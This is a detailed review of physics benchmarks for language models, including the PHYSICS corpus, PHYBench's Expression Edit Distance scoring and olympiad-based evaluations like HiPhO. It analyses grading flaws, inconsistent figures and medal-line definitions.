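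The published figures also contradict one another. A grader that rejected everything would be right on all 1,066 wrong answers and score 47.6%, which is better than the 38.62% reported for the rules alone. To score that low on these 2,238 pairs, the rules must have accepted at least 200 wrong answers. The combined grader would have accepted the same 200, so it could not have scored above 91% or accepted only one wrong answer. The accuracies may therefore come from a different set with a smaller share of wrong answers. The reported 95.92% isn't even a possible score on 2,238 pairs, since 2,146 correct verdicts make 95.89% and 2,147 make 95.93%.

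Most of the grading errors the team published are correct answers that the grader rejected. It rejected "4/5, −1/2" when the reference was 0.8 s and −0.5 cm. It also rejected 1,000,000 kHz on a multiple-choice question where the correct option, C, was 10⁹ Hz, the same frequency.

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, built a harder test from real model responses. The physics questions came from the PHYSICS corpus, and some of the same people worked on both projects. Eight models answered questions from five fields, and five language models judged the answers. The group kept the cases on which the judges disagreed, and at least two people with a university degree labelled each one. The group also added correct answers rewritten in other forms, which make up 150 of the 500 cases in each field. Right and wrong answers are equally common, so guessing scores 50%.

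On the physics cases, xVerify scored 55.6%, barely better than guessing, and GPT-5 scored 74.6%. The larger version of SCI-Verifier, the group's own grader, scored 79.6%. Like xVerify, it has 8 billion parameters, but it writes a few hundred tokens of reasoning before giving a verdict, whereas xVerify answers with a single token. The comparison leaves out physics-xVerify, so that model's accuracy on disputed real answers remains unknown.

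SCI-Verifier's lead over GPT-5 may partly reflect the group's labelling habits, since its training examples came from the same collection as the test. The lead nearly disappears on two tests from other groups. SCI-Verifier scores 93.0% to GPT-5's 91.8% on VerifierBench, and 90.3% to GPT-5's 90.4% on VerifyBench-Hard. All the graders would do better on ordinary responses, because most of those are clearly right or clearly wrong.

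### The 2025 scores

Zheng and colleagues tested 23 models. OpenAI's o3 came first with 58.9%, and DeepSeek-R1, the best open-weight model, followed with 55.3%. The table lists the percentage of items solved by eight of the models.

| Model | Rules only | Rules and physics-xVerify | High school | Olympiad | Undergraduate, other subjects | Physics students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 23.30 | 58.90 | 87.50 | 71.81 | 73.10 | 52.06 |
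| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.55 | 55.30 | 83.33 | 59.69 | 67.46 | 49.85 |
| QwQ-32B | 20.65 | 53.30 | 85.42 | 56.12 | 68.18 | 47.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 21.60 | 48.75 | 68.75 | 53.57 | 58.85 | 44.17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.30 | 46.75 | 87.50 | 60.64 | 55.95 | 41.03 |
| Grok 3 (Think) | 25.10 | 46.40 | 56.25 | 54.79 | 55.24 | 42.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.50 | 45.65 | 79.17 | 52.04 | 60.05 | 39.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.45 | 45.05 | 77.08 | 43.37 | 63.16 | 38.49 |

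The team concluded that the best models "still stumble over real physics", pointing out that o3 scored nearly 90% on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. They were also surprised that most models did worse on olympiad problems than on undergraduate problems for students of other subjects. Their explanation is that the undergraduate problems mostly need knowledge, which models have, while olympiad problems need longer reasoning.

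The scores depend heavily on the physics-xVerify model. Rules alone accepted 466 of o3's 2,000 responses, and physics-xVerify accepted another 712, or 60% of o3's successes. With rules alone, o3 would rank below DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The order in the table is also odd, since Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, finished slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's strongest models at the time.

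Scores from different graders are hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues also used their grader on a sample of UGPhysics, where o3 scored 45.05%, less than the 49.8% that the much weaker o1-mini had scored on UGPhysics with MARJ. Either physics-xVerify rejects many answers that GPT-4o would accept, or MARJ accepts many that it shouldn't.

Experts classified 100 wrong answers from Grok 3 by cause. They attributed nearly 60% to missing or misapplied knowledge of physics and the rest to misread questions and faulty calculation. One problem was to find the period of a rod of length l that hangs from its upper end and sweeps out a cone at an angle θ to the vertical. Each piece of the rod contributes a torque proportional to the square of its distance from the pivot, and the average of that square is l²/3. Grok 3 treated the rod as if all its mass were at the centre, which gives l²/4. Its answer,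 π√(2l cos θ/g), is 13% shorter than the correct period, 2π√(2l cos θ/3g).

In the other printed example, Grok 3 lost a factor of 1,000 when calculating the weight of a raindrop 2 mm in radius. It concluded that the drop falls at 0.231 m/s instead of the correct speed of about 9.7 m/s. Both examples show clear model errors. But Grok 3 scored 12 points below o3, so its mistakes are weak evidence for the team's claim that "even the most advanced models" lack sufficient knowledge of physics.

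All these scores are historical. PHYBench is another set of problems, ranging from school to olympiad level. Ansari and colleagues traced 53 of a 2026 model's 56 persistent failures on it to faulty questions or grading.

### Training on the corpus

To test the training data, the team needed detailed solutions, which many textbooks don't print. They had QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, attempt the training problems in eight rounds, and kept 4,000 solutions that they describe as detailed and accurate. This method favours problems that QwQ-32B could already solve. The rest of the 14,568 training items have only a short solution or a final answer and weren't used in the experiment.

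They then fine-tuned seven small models on the 4,000 solutions, continuing each model's training with three passes through these examples. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved before and after.

| Model | PHYSICS corpus | GPQA (physics) | OlympiadBench (physics) | UGPhysics | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.65 → 19.00 | 28.19 → 31.27 | 15.95 → 19.94 | 14.34 → 19.18 | 62.40 → 63.20 |
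| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.30 → 32.85 | 35.68 → 42.73 | 23.36 → 31.90 | 19.67 → 27.74 | 76.00 → 81.60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.65 → 40.20 | 44.93 → 60.35 | 29.34 → 45.86 | 26.53 → 41.92 | 80.16 → 89.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.18 → 18.44 | 23.84 → 31.94 | 5.98 → 16.24 | 7.29 → 19.73 | 38.12 → 47.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.36 → 21.94 | 24.45 → 34.86 | 7.41 → 16.95 | 12.59 → 21.68 | 45.67 → 49.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.84 → 10.12 | 18.39 → 20.21 | 5.98 → 8.26 | 10.24 → 12.04 | 15.25 → 18.50 |
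| Mistral 8B | 13.74 → 17.93 | 28.30 → 32.87 | 11.97 → 15.95 | 15.20 → 18.92 | 54.03 → 58.48 |

Every model improved on every test, including those with problems from outside the corpus. Qwen2.5-14B gained 12.55 points on the corpus's own test but more than 15 on each of the other three physics tests. If the model had mainly memorised exercises that recur in the test items, its largest gain should have been on the corpus's own test. Larger Qwen models gained more. On GPQA-Diamond (a harder selection of GPQA questions) and MMLU-Pro, which both cover many subjects besides physics, the 3B model gained only about half a point, while the 14B model gained 10.0 and 7.5 points.

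The models may have improved at mathematics by learning QwQ-32B's style of solution rather than physics. QwQ-32B writes long solutions that check their own steps, and a small model that imitates this style may improve at any calculation, whatever the subject of the examples. The team could have separated the two effects by fine-tuning the same models on 4,000 of QwQ-32B's solutions to mathematics problems, but they report no such control.

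The researchers compared their method with three others, SimpleRL, General-Reasoner and Absolute Zero, all starting from base versions of Qwen2.5, which had not been trained to follow instructions. At 14 billion parameters, the model trained on the corpus led on all four physics tests, scoring 35.13% on the corpus's test problems against 31.77% for the best of the other methods. At 7 billion, it led on three and lost narrowly to General-Reasoner on UGPhysics. Because the methods differ in training procedure as well as data, the comparison can't show how much the physics problems contributed.

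The gains on AIME 2025 look very large but are the least reliable. Qwen2.5-14B went from 0% to 22.5%, averaged over 16 runs. The initial 0% is strange because the raw version of the same model, which is usually worse at such tasks, scored 3.33%. Something other than mathematical skill, such as the format of the answers, may have lowered the first score.

The grader, physics-xVerify, adds a smaller uncertainty. The team trained it on answers to 60 physics questions from GPQA and 45 problems from MATH-500, then used it to grade models on both benchmarks. But the same grader marked the models before and after training, so most of any bias should cancel.

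Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TIRE*, ran a better-controlled comparison of training data. They generated 19,000 physics problems from a library of formulas, each listed with the conditions under which it applies, and compared them with five other datasets, using the same amount of data from each. Across three models and four benchmarks, training on their problems led to scores 2.86 points higher on average than training on the best of the other datasets. Qwen2.5-14B gained far more, 12.55 points, over its score without this training, which suggests that any good set of worked solutions would produce much of such a gain.

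### Later use of the corpus

Researchers outside the team have been able to use the corpus mainly as a test. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues noted in April 2026 that only the test part was public. They trained models without any textbook problems. Their program assembled random scenes from pulleys, blocks and other parts, ran them in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and turned the recorded motion into questions, such as what a block's velocity is after three seconds. A model earned a reward when its answer was within 5% of the simulator's value.

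After training on about 6,400 such questions, Qwen2.5-32B improved on the mechanics problems in the PHYSICS test, on OlympiadBench, and on an Indian entrance exam. The simulator's problems cover mostly mechanics, so they can't replace textbooks in subjects such as optics or thermodynamics. But the simulator can generate unlimited problems and computes every answer, so nobody has to extract answers from scanned pages.

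Other physics training sets come from different sources. *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026), for example, describes a set of 12,000 text problems drawn from two larger science collections, SCP-116K and MegaScience.

If the team releases the training part, most of its problems will come without detailed reasoning. Researchers can still train a model on bare answers, but an answer doesn't determine the reasoning that leads to it. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in physics, chemistry and multilingual tasks in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*. They first trained a specialist model on questions and final answers alone. The specialist then wrote full solutions, and they trained a student model on the solutions that reached the right answer. The method used to train the specialist strongly affected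 the student. Methods that kept the specialist close to the original model preserved more of its general ability, and the student ended up with the same balance between general ability and specialist skill.

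## PHYBench: original problems with symbolic answers

PHYBench consists of 500 problems stated in words, each with a single formula as its answer. Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Peking University's School of Physics, released it in April 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS later that year. The problems range from high-school to olympiad level and cover mechanics, electromagnetism, thermodynamics, optics, modern physics and a category labelled advanced physics. They need no specialist knowledge, but the average written solution is about 3,000 characters long.

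One of the mechanics problems has three balls of mass m hanging from the ceiling in a vertical line, joined by three strings of length l. A hammer blow gives the top ball a horizontal speed v₀, and the task is to find the tension in the middle string at that instant. The top ball starts moving on a circle around its point of suspension, so it accelerates upwards at v₀²/l. Relative to the top ball, the second ball moves sideways at v₀ on a circle of the same radius, which adds another v₀²/l. The third ball is at rest relative to the second and shares its acceleration, 2v₀²/l. The middle string carries the weight of the two lower balls and accelerates both, so T = 2mg + 4mv₀²/l.

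### From 757 candidates to 500 problems

The team recruited 178 physics students to contribute and refine questions. Contributors wrote questions that each describe a physical situation and ask for a formula for one quantity in it. Reviewers then checked that each question was precisely worded, could be solved from the text alone and had one unambiguous expression as its answer. The review platform showed several language-model solutions beside each question, which helped reviewers spot ambiguous wording. Testing continued in rounds until the models answered every question in the required format. Finally, students solved the problems and commented on the wording. The final set contains 500 of the 757 candidate questions.

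Qiu and colleagues state on the project website that they did not select problems for being hard for AI. This is a sound choice, because a benchmark that keeps only the problems models fail also tends to keep problems with wrong reference answers.

The team describes the origin of the problems somewhat inconsistently. In the NeurIPS abstract, Qiu and colleagues call all 500 problems original and present this as protection against contamination. On the website, they are "almost entirely" original. But in the May 2025 version of the paper, the team also writes that the questions are adapted from exercises for humans and that the sources include publicly available problems. Many of the questions probably ask something new about familiar situations, such as the rope around three balls, which is a common kind of statics exercise. A model that has seen the source of such a problem may remember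 the method even if the target quantity has changed. The 100 published solutions have also weakened the protection, since later models may have trained on them.

Qiu and colleagues sampled 36 physics problems with symbolic answers from OlympiadBench and found 14 of doubtful quality. In one, solvers must give the speed of an updraught that keeps a soap bubble afloat in terms of five named quantities, but the reference answer also contains the surface tension, which is not among them. Models that gave the expected formula, 2ρₛR₀gt/(3η), were marked wrong.

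Their own review let similar mistakes through. In one PHYBench problem, two spacecraft move at equal speeds relative to a medium, which itself flows at an unknown velocity u. An observer measures the spacecraft's velocities as v₁ and v₂, at an acute angle α to each other, and the task is to find the smallest possible u. Equal speeds relative to the medium require γ₁(1 − **u**·**v₁**/c²) = γ₂(1 − **u**·**v₂**/c²), where γ is the usual relativistic factor 1/√(1 − v²/c²) for each craft. Rearranging gives **u**·(γ₁**v₁** − γ₂**v₂**) = c²(γ₁ − γ₂), and u is smallest when it points along the vector in brackets:

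u = c²|γ₁ − γ₂| / √(γ₁²v₁² + γ₂²v₂² − 2γ₁γ₂v₁v₂ cos α).

GPT-5.6-Sol gave this answer in 2026. Ansari and colleagues report that the reference answer is a long expression that simplifies to zero. Zero can't be right in general, because in a medium at rest the observer would measure the same speed for both craft.

### The Expression Edit Distance score

Most benchmarks score an answer as right or wrong. PHYBench also gives partial credit to a wrong formula that resembles the right one, through a measure that the team named the Expression Edit Distance (EED) score. No language model takes part in the grading. The program works as follows:

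1. It extracts the formula from the box at the end of the response and removes formatting commands.
2. It converts the LaTeX into an expression that SymPy can handle. It assumes that every symbol stands for a positive quantity, which makes simplification faster.
3. It simplifies the response and the reference answer and tests whether they are equal, by algebra and by numerical checks. Equal expressions score 100.
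4. If they differ, it turns both into trees and finds the cheapest set of edits that changes one tree into the other.
5. It divides the cost of those edits by the number of nodes in the reference tree. The result is the relative distance r, which determines the score.

The scoring rule is:

- 100 if r = 0;
- 60 − 100r if r lies between 0 and 0.6;
- 0 if r is 0.6 or more.

An error at any step, such as a formula that the converter can't parse, also gives zero.

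In an expression tree, each number, symbol, function and operation is a node, with its inputs, if any, below it. The team illustrates the edits with the expressions 2L sin ωt and 2L sin 2ωt. Suppose the first is the reference answer. Its top node is a multiplication, with 2, L and the sine below it. Below the sine is another multiplication, with ω and t below that. The tree has seven nodes if a product counts as one node however many factors it has, as in SymPy. The program inserts one node, the extra 2, to get 2L sin 2ωt, so r = 1/7 and the score is 60 − 14.3 = 45.7.

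An edit can insert a node, delete one or change its label, and each counts as 1 regardless of what the node means. Replacing the length L with the time t in the same answer would also be one edit and score 45.7, although the result would no longer have the right units. The team acknowledges this and suggests adding a check of dimensions. A single edit also lowers the score more when the reference answer is shorter. A wrong sign in the six-node answer −g/(2R) brings the score down to 43.3, whereas one wrong number in a formula of 33 nodes leaves it at 57.

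The team added a discount for errors that affect a whole term. Their example is an electric potential with three parts, due to an external field, a charge and a dipole:

V = −E₀r cos θ + Q/(4πε₀r) + p cos θ/(8πεr²).

As written, the tree has 33 nodes, 14 of them in the dipole term. A response that omits the dipole but gets the rest right has made one physical mistake, but deleting the term node by node adds 14 to the edit distance, so r = 0.42 and the score is 17.6. The program can therefore also insert or delete a whole subtree. For a subtree of x nodes, this adds x to the distance if x is at most 5, and 5 + 0.6(x − 5) if it is larger. Deleting the dipole term then adds 10.4, and the score is 28.5. Deleting the entire reference always adds more than 60% of its size, so an answer with nothing in common with the reference still scores zero.

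### Fewer problems for the same comparison?

Weak models fail most problems on a hard test, and right-or-wrong scoring gives every failure a zero, whether the model dropped a factor of 2 or wrote nonsense. The EED score might give the first answer 50 points and the second none, so each problem provides more information about how the models differ.

Qiu and colleagues estimate that the EED score increases sample efficiency by 204%, meaning that 500 problems scored this way give about as precise a result as 1,500 problems marked right or wrong. They calculated this by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the results to see how much the average score varies. For each model, they divided the standard error by the score to get a relative uncertainty. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this was 3.47% with the EED score and 5.38% with accuracy. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of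 the number of problems, so squaring the ratio of these two figures shows that accuracy would need 2.4 times as many problems to be as precise. The average over 19 models and settings was 3.04 times as many, a gain of 204%.

This measure goes up when a grader gives out more points. Suppose a grader gave every wrong answer 60 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average would rise to about 75 and its standard error would fall to 0.8, so by the same formula this grader would be 26 times as efficient as accuracy, although it would rank all models exactly as accuracy does. The team noticed a version of this problem when raising the maximum for a wrong answer from 60 to 70 increased the efficiency, and they called the increase an artefact. With a maximum of 50, the efficiency fell to between 175% and 217% of the value for accuracy, depending on how steeply the score drops with r.

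A fairer test is how many standard errors separate two models. By the team's figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 are 5.0 standard errors apart on the EED score and 4.5 on accuracy, so accuracy would need only about 22% more problems to separate them as clearly. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much weaker GPT-4o, it would need 56% more. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were slightly easier to tell apart by accuracy. The graded score helps in most of these comparisons, though by much less than 204%. It helps only if formulas that look alike reflect similar understanding and the program can parse the models' answers.

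### The 2025 scores and the students

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models but far below the students. The table gives the models' averages from the bootstrap analysis, which differ slightly from the headline accuracies. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the average EED score of the answers not counted as correct.

| Solver | Accuracy (%) | EED score | Average EED of rejected answers |
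|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 61.9 | 70.4 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.65 | 49.40 | 20 |
| o3 (high) | 34.58 | 46.30 | 18 |
| o4-mini (high) | 29.33 | 41.95 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.88 | 37.78 | 17 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 15.25 | 27.12 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.18 | 23.71 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 6.89 | 15.35 | 9 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.58 | 4.54 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.70 | 3.19 | 3 |

The human baseline comes from 81 physics students at Peking University, 50 of them gold medallists in the Chinese Physics Olympiad. Each had three hours for eight problems, or about 22 minutes per problem, while the models had no comparable time limit. The team kept 559 valid answer sheets for problems in the released set, little more than one per problem. The reported standard error of 2.1 points is what 559 independent answers would give. The true error is probably larger, because each student answered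 about seven of these problems and strong students tend to get more of them right. The best quarter of students scored 71.4%.

In the breakdown by subject, 11 of the 13 models scored below their own average in modern physics, but six scored above it in advanced physics, which was DeepSeek-R1's best subject. The team's statement on the website that most models struggle with both subjects therefore fits modern physics better than advanced physics.

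The team also gave several models up to 32 attempts at each of the 100 public problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 38.7% in a single attempt and 65.9% in at least one of 32, but choosing its most common answer gave only 42.0%. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 25.1%, 50.9% and 28.7%. The team concluded that models can often produce the right answer but can't recognise it. The program may also have accepted a correct formula written one way and rejected it written another, in which case more attempts would raise the share of problems with at least one accepted answer.

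### The errors the team traced

Qiu and colleagues sorted model errors into two kinds. In "physical perception" errors, the model misjudges the situation, for example by overlooking a force or a motion. In "robust reasoning" errors, it sets the problem up correctly but then makes a mistake in the algebra.

PHYBench's example of a perception error is the problem of the three hanging balls. DeepSeek-R1 missed that the middle string starts to rotate when the top ball moves. It therefore gave all three balls the same upward acceleration, v₀²/l, and got a tension of 2mg + 2mv₀²/l in the middle string instead of 2mg + 4mv₀²/l. The team describes this as easy for average college students and reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 also failed.

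The EED score barely reflects how serious the mistake is. The reference as written has 14 nodes and the response gets one of them wrong, so it would score 52.9. If SymPy first rewrites the reference as 2m(gl + 2v₀²)/l, the tree has 15 nodes and the response is two edits away, so it would score 46.7. On the website, the team interprets scores between 30 and 60 as errors in a coefficient and lower scores as errors in the structure of the answer. By that rule, misunderstanding how the strings move would count as a coefficient error, just as a multiplication mistake would.

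The example of an algebra error has a mirror of mass m already moving at a fraction β₀ of the speed of light. Light of total energy E hits it from behind, and the question is its final speed. DeepSeek-R1 chose the right equations and got lost in a long derivation. A short route exists: adding the equation for energy to c times the equation for momentum removes the reflected light, whose energy enters the two with opposite signs. This leaves

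√((1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)) = √((1 + β₀)/(1 − β₀)) + 2E/(mc²),

and if D is the right-hand side, then β₁ = (D² − 1)/(D² + 1).

In a further experiment, the team planted mistakes in a half-finished solution and asked models to continue it. The problem asks for the temperature of the Martian atmosphere at height h, and most of the mistakes alter the law of gravity. When the solution used 1/R² instead of 1/(R + h)², where R is the radius of Mars, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 97% to 37%. Some models copied the error without comment, while others noticed that gravity should weaken with height or that the units no longer matched. However, all the published alterations concern this one problem. Treating gravity as constant is also a common approximation near a planet's surface, so a model that accepted the altered law may have taken it for a deliberate simplification.

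### A correct rope tension that scored zero

The rope problem shows the main weakness of the scoring. The EED scorer failed to match GPT-5.6-Sol's P/(3√6) with the reference answer, √6P/18, although the two are equal. According to Ansari and colleagues, it scored the answer 0.0, without even the partial credit that a nearly correct formula earns.

A step before the comparison, such as the conversion from LaTeX, probably failed, and the program returned its default score of zero. The algebra is unlikely to be the cause. SymPy automatically rewrites 1/(3√6) as √6/18, so the two answers should match exactly if they reach the comparison. Ansari and colleagues print both answers but do not trace the fault. Their audit gave the model up to five attempts at each problem and kept the response with the highest EED score. If the printed answer comes from that run, all five attempts at the rope problem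 scored zero.

Grading failures don't affect all models equally. On the 100 public problems, the original scorer gave GPT-5.6-Sol an average accuracy of 26.5% over four attempts, below the 38.7% that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached in 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5%. After physicists removed faulty questions and replaced the grader, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored about 90%. The original 20-point difference between them had come mainly from how they wrote their formulas.

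This casts doubt on the 2025 ranking as well. QwQ-32B scored 53.3% on the PHYSICS corpus, just behind DeepSeek-R1, but only 1.58% on PHYBench. Qiu and colleagues suggest that long problems or weak physical perception may explain the low PHYBench score. But QwQ-32B's rejected answers earned an average of 3 points out of 60, so nearly all must have scored zero. A capable model's wrong formulas would usually have something in common with the reference answer. Unreadable or missing answers would produce so many zeros, and Qiu and colleagues note that zeros caused by bad formatting were especially common among distilled models.

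The team doesn't describe how the students' answers were entered into the scoring program, which matters for the comparison with humans. The students have an EED score, so someone must have entered their formulas as LaTeX, and the average for their rejected answers is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This suggests that students and models were scored the same way. But a person typing in a formula can correct it when the program fails to parse it, while the models' output went in unedited. If the students' answers all parsed and some of the models' didn't, part of the 25-point gap comes from formatting errors.

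Gemini 2.5 Pro would have equalled the students only if about 40% of its rejected answers had been correct. The physicists who audited GPT-5.6-Sol's persistent failures blamed the grader for 40 of 56, but that model is much stronger, so a larger share of its rejected answers would be right. Nobody has regraded the 2025 responses. The students may well have been better than every model of the time, but the published figures can't establish by how much. Defective problems, such as the one with the two spacecraft, would have lowered both the students' and the models' scores.

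### Changes since release

Qiu and colleagues published the scoring code on 25 April 2025 and revised it on 9 May after suggestions from users. The dataset page doesn't list what changed. The version in the NeurIPS proceedings keeps the main accuracy figures and the 204% gain.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), who introduced *CMPhysBench*, a set of 520 graduate-level problems in condensed matter physics, described the EED score as highly sensitive to LaTeX formatting. They replaced it with the Scalable Expression Edit Distance (SEED), which still compares trees and gives partial credit but cleans the formula more thoroughly before conversion. For example, it balances brackets and recognises multiplication without a sign, as in 2x. SEED also handles answers that PHYBench excludes, such as equations, intervals, lists and numbers with units. It moves all terms of an equation to one side before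 comparing.

Wang and colleagues tested SEED by comparing its scores with human experts' ratings, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when both put the answers in the same order. SEED reached 0.90, compared with 0.56 for GPT-4o as a judge and 0.41 for the rules from OlympiadBench. The team designed SEED for the kinds of answers in PHYBench, so it might do less well on other benchmarks. Its partial credit also raises total scores, typically to five to nine points above the accuracy that experts assigned.

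Outsiders still can't rescore PHYBench as a whole. Ansari and colleagues asked the team for the 400 unpublished solutions and did not receive them.

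## Physics olympiad papers as a test of models

Physics olympiads already have human scores to compare models against, so researchers don't need to recruit students and give them an exam, as the PHYBench team did. Every year several hundred of the world's best school students sit the same paper, examiners mark it against a detailed scheme, and the organisers publish the results. Researchers can give a model the same problems and see where its score falls among the contestants'.

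### The exam and its marking scheme

The International Physics Olympiad (IPhO) began in Poland in 1967 with five countries, and more than 90 took part in 2025. Each country sends up to five students, who sit two five-hour exams on different days. The theory exam has three long problems worth 10 points each, and the experimental exam is worth 20 points. The organisers give medals to the contestants with the highest totals out of 50. At the 2025 olympiad in France, 37 of the 406 contestants won gold, and the best total was 43.2, according to Physics Today's *France hosts 55th International Physics Olympiad* (2025).

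The first theory problem of the 2025 olympiad ranged from the hydrogen atom to the rotation of galaxies. The second was about Cox's timepiece, an 18th-century clock powered by changes in air pressure, and the third was about bubbles in champagne. The official marking scheme divides the 30 points among 205 steps, an average of about 0.15 each. In one part, contestants find the mass M of a galaxy's central bulge from a graph of orbital speed v against distance r. Outside the bulge v = √(GM/r), where G is the gravitational constant, so M = v²r/G. The scheme has one line for reading a point off the curve and another that gives 0.1 points for a mass within 25% of 9 × 10⁸ solar masses. A contestant who derives the formula but misreads the graph loses a fraction of a point.

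### What a theory score leaves out

The IPhO scores for models in this section cover only theory, which is worth 30 of the 50 points, because a language model can't handle apparatus. In 2025 the experimental tasks included building a Gouy balance, which detects a magnetic force as a change in weight, and using it to measure the Earth's magnetic field. Experimental skill is partly separate from skill at theory. Physics Today reports that the student with the best theory score came second overall, and the student with the best experimental score came eighth.

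Yu and colleagues, who built the HiPhO benchmark from recent olympiad papers, also leave out theory marks that require a drawing, which reduces the 2025 theory paper from 30 points to 29.4.

Language models cannot handle lab equipment, so the closest they can come to the experimental exam is analysing measurements made by others. The International Olympiad on Astronomy and Astrophysics has a separate exam for this, in which students work from real light curves, spectra and star catalogues. *Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad* (Pinheiro, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports how five models scored on the theory and data-analysis exams from 2022 to 2025, with two experts marking each solution by the official rubric. Four of the five did worse on data analysis than on theory, by 10 to 13 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.6% on theory and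 75.7% on data analysis, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 64.7% and 54.8%. GPT-5 did better on data analysis, with 88.5% against 84.2% on theory, which the team credits to fewer mistakes in reading and drawing plots.

The gap between theory and data analysis matters more when the models are ranked against students. In 2025 all five models would have placed in the top ten on theory. On data analysis, GPT-5 would have come sixth, but Claude Opus 4.1 117th and Claude Sonnet 4 177th, below the median student. There are only eight data-analysis problems over the four years, so the averages are rough. The 2025 exam took place in August, five months after the latest date in any of the models' training data, according to their developers.

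### HiPhO and its medal lines

OlympiadBench, the earlier competition benchmark, included IPhO problems only up to 2021 and graded only the final answer. HiPhO instead uses thirteen complete exam papers from 2024 and 2025. They come from seven competitions, ranging from the IPhO and its Asian and European counterparts to F=MA, a multiple-choice mechanics test that American students take to qualify for the next round.

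The score for each problem is the higher of its answer mark and its step mark. Gemini 2.5 Flash does the step marking. It is given one line of the official scheme at a time and returns only a number. To check this marking, the team had a human expert mark two models' solutions to the 2024 IPhO paper. The expert gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.8 points and Claude Sonnet 4 18.7, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's step marks totaled 24.6 and 18.3. With GPT-4o as the judge, both totals were more than four points below the expert's.

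The totals are close, but the judge and the expert disagreed more on individual parts of the exam, which the team split into six. The judge gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 6.0 points on one part where the expert gave 4.4, and 2.8 on another where the expert gave 3.8. The absolute differences across all six parts sum to 3.8 points. An exam total is therefore more reliable than the mark for any one part, as long as the errors keep cancelling.

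HiPhO then awards medals to the models. The IPhO organisers decide medals on theory and experiment together, so there are no official medal lines for theory alone. Yu and colleagues set each line at the lowest theory score among the students who won that medal. Each line therefore depends on a single student, who may have had a strong experimental exam and a weak theory paper. The bronze line for 2024 is 3.6 points out of 30.

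Other competitions needed different rules for medals. In the Nordic-Baltic olympiad, theory and experiment share one paper, so the medal line is a total score and models get zero for the experimental questions. For two contests in southern China, the organisers publish only Hong Kong students' scores. F=MA gives no medals, so HiPhO used the cutoff for the next round as the gold line and estimated the silver and bronze lines from the conventions of a different contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result in the original HiPhO paper, with 12 golds and one silver, but these medals differ considerably in worth. The silver was for the 2025 European olympiad, where no model reached the gold line.

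HiPhO sets its gold line for the 2025 IPhO theory paper at 19.7, which it describes as the lowest theory score among gold medallists. *Physics Supernova* (Qiu, Shi and colleagues, 2025; not the Qiu who led PHYBench) gives that score as 19.4. Neither team explains the difference. The drawing marks that HiPhO leaves out can't be the reason, since subtracting them from students' scores would make its line lower, not higher. One of the teams may have misread a score or used a different version of the results. No score in either team's results for the 2025 paper falls between the two figures, so the discrepancy changes no medal there.

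The choice of definition matters much more. *Physics Supernova* also ranks contestants by theory alone, and the 37th-ranked contestant scored 20.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 20.2 in HiPhO, gets a gold medal by the first definition but falls outside the top 37 in the theory ranking.

Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceArena*, use a third figure for the gold line, 23.4, which they describe as a theory-score aggregate from the official rankings. It can't be the minimum for gold, because the gold medallists' median theory score was 22.8, and at least 19 of the 37 would have missed it. The figure may be the medallists' average. A report that a model won gold or silver on this paper means little without the line used. Claude Opus 4.7's 22.29 in *ScienceArena* is below gold there, but would be well above it in HiPhO.

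### The 2025 theory paper, from 21 points to 30

The 2025 theory exam took place on 21 July. The table shows the progress since then, with the best result from each of four evaluations. HiPhO and *Physics Supernova* are from 2025. *P1-VL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the HiPhO table to newer models, and Yichen Huang's *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* is from March 2026.

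| Evaluation | Model | Tools | Attempts | Grader | Average score | Paper public before the model's release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues (HiPhO) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.7 of 29.4 | No |
| *Physics Supernova* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Figure reader, answer reviewer, progress summaries | 5 | Human experts, some of them olympiad medallists | 23.5 of 30 | No |
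| Luo and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | None | 8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.2 of 29.4 | Yes |
| *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Python for measuring figures, merging of several solutions | 5 | Huang, by hand | 30 of 30 | Yes |

Physics Supernova is an agent, a program in which a language model plans its own steps and calls tools as needed. One tool sends high-resolution figures to a separate model used only to read them, and another checks draft answers for errors. The agent's average score over five attempts would have ranked 14th among the 406 contestants on theory, above the median gold medallist. Gemini 2.5 Pro without the tools scored 21.4 and would have ranked 30th. The gain of 2.1 points is about three and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

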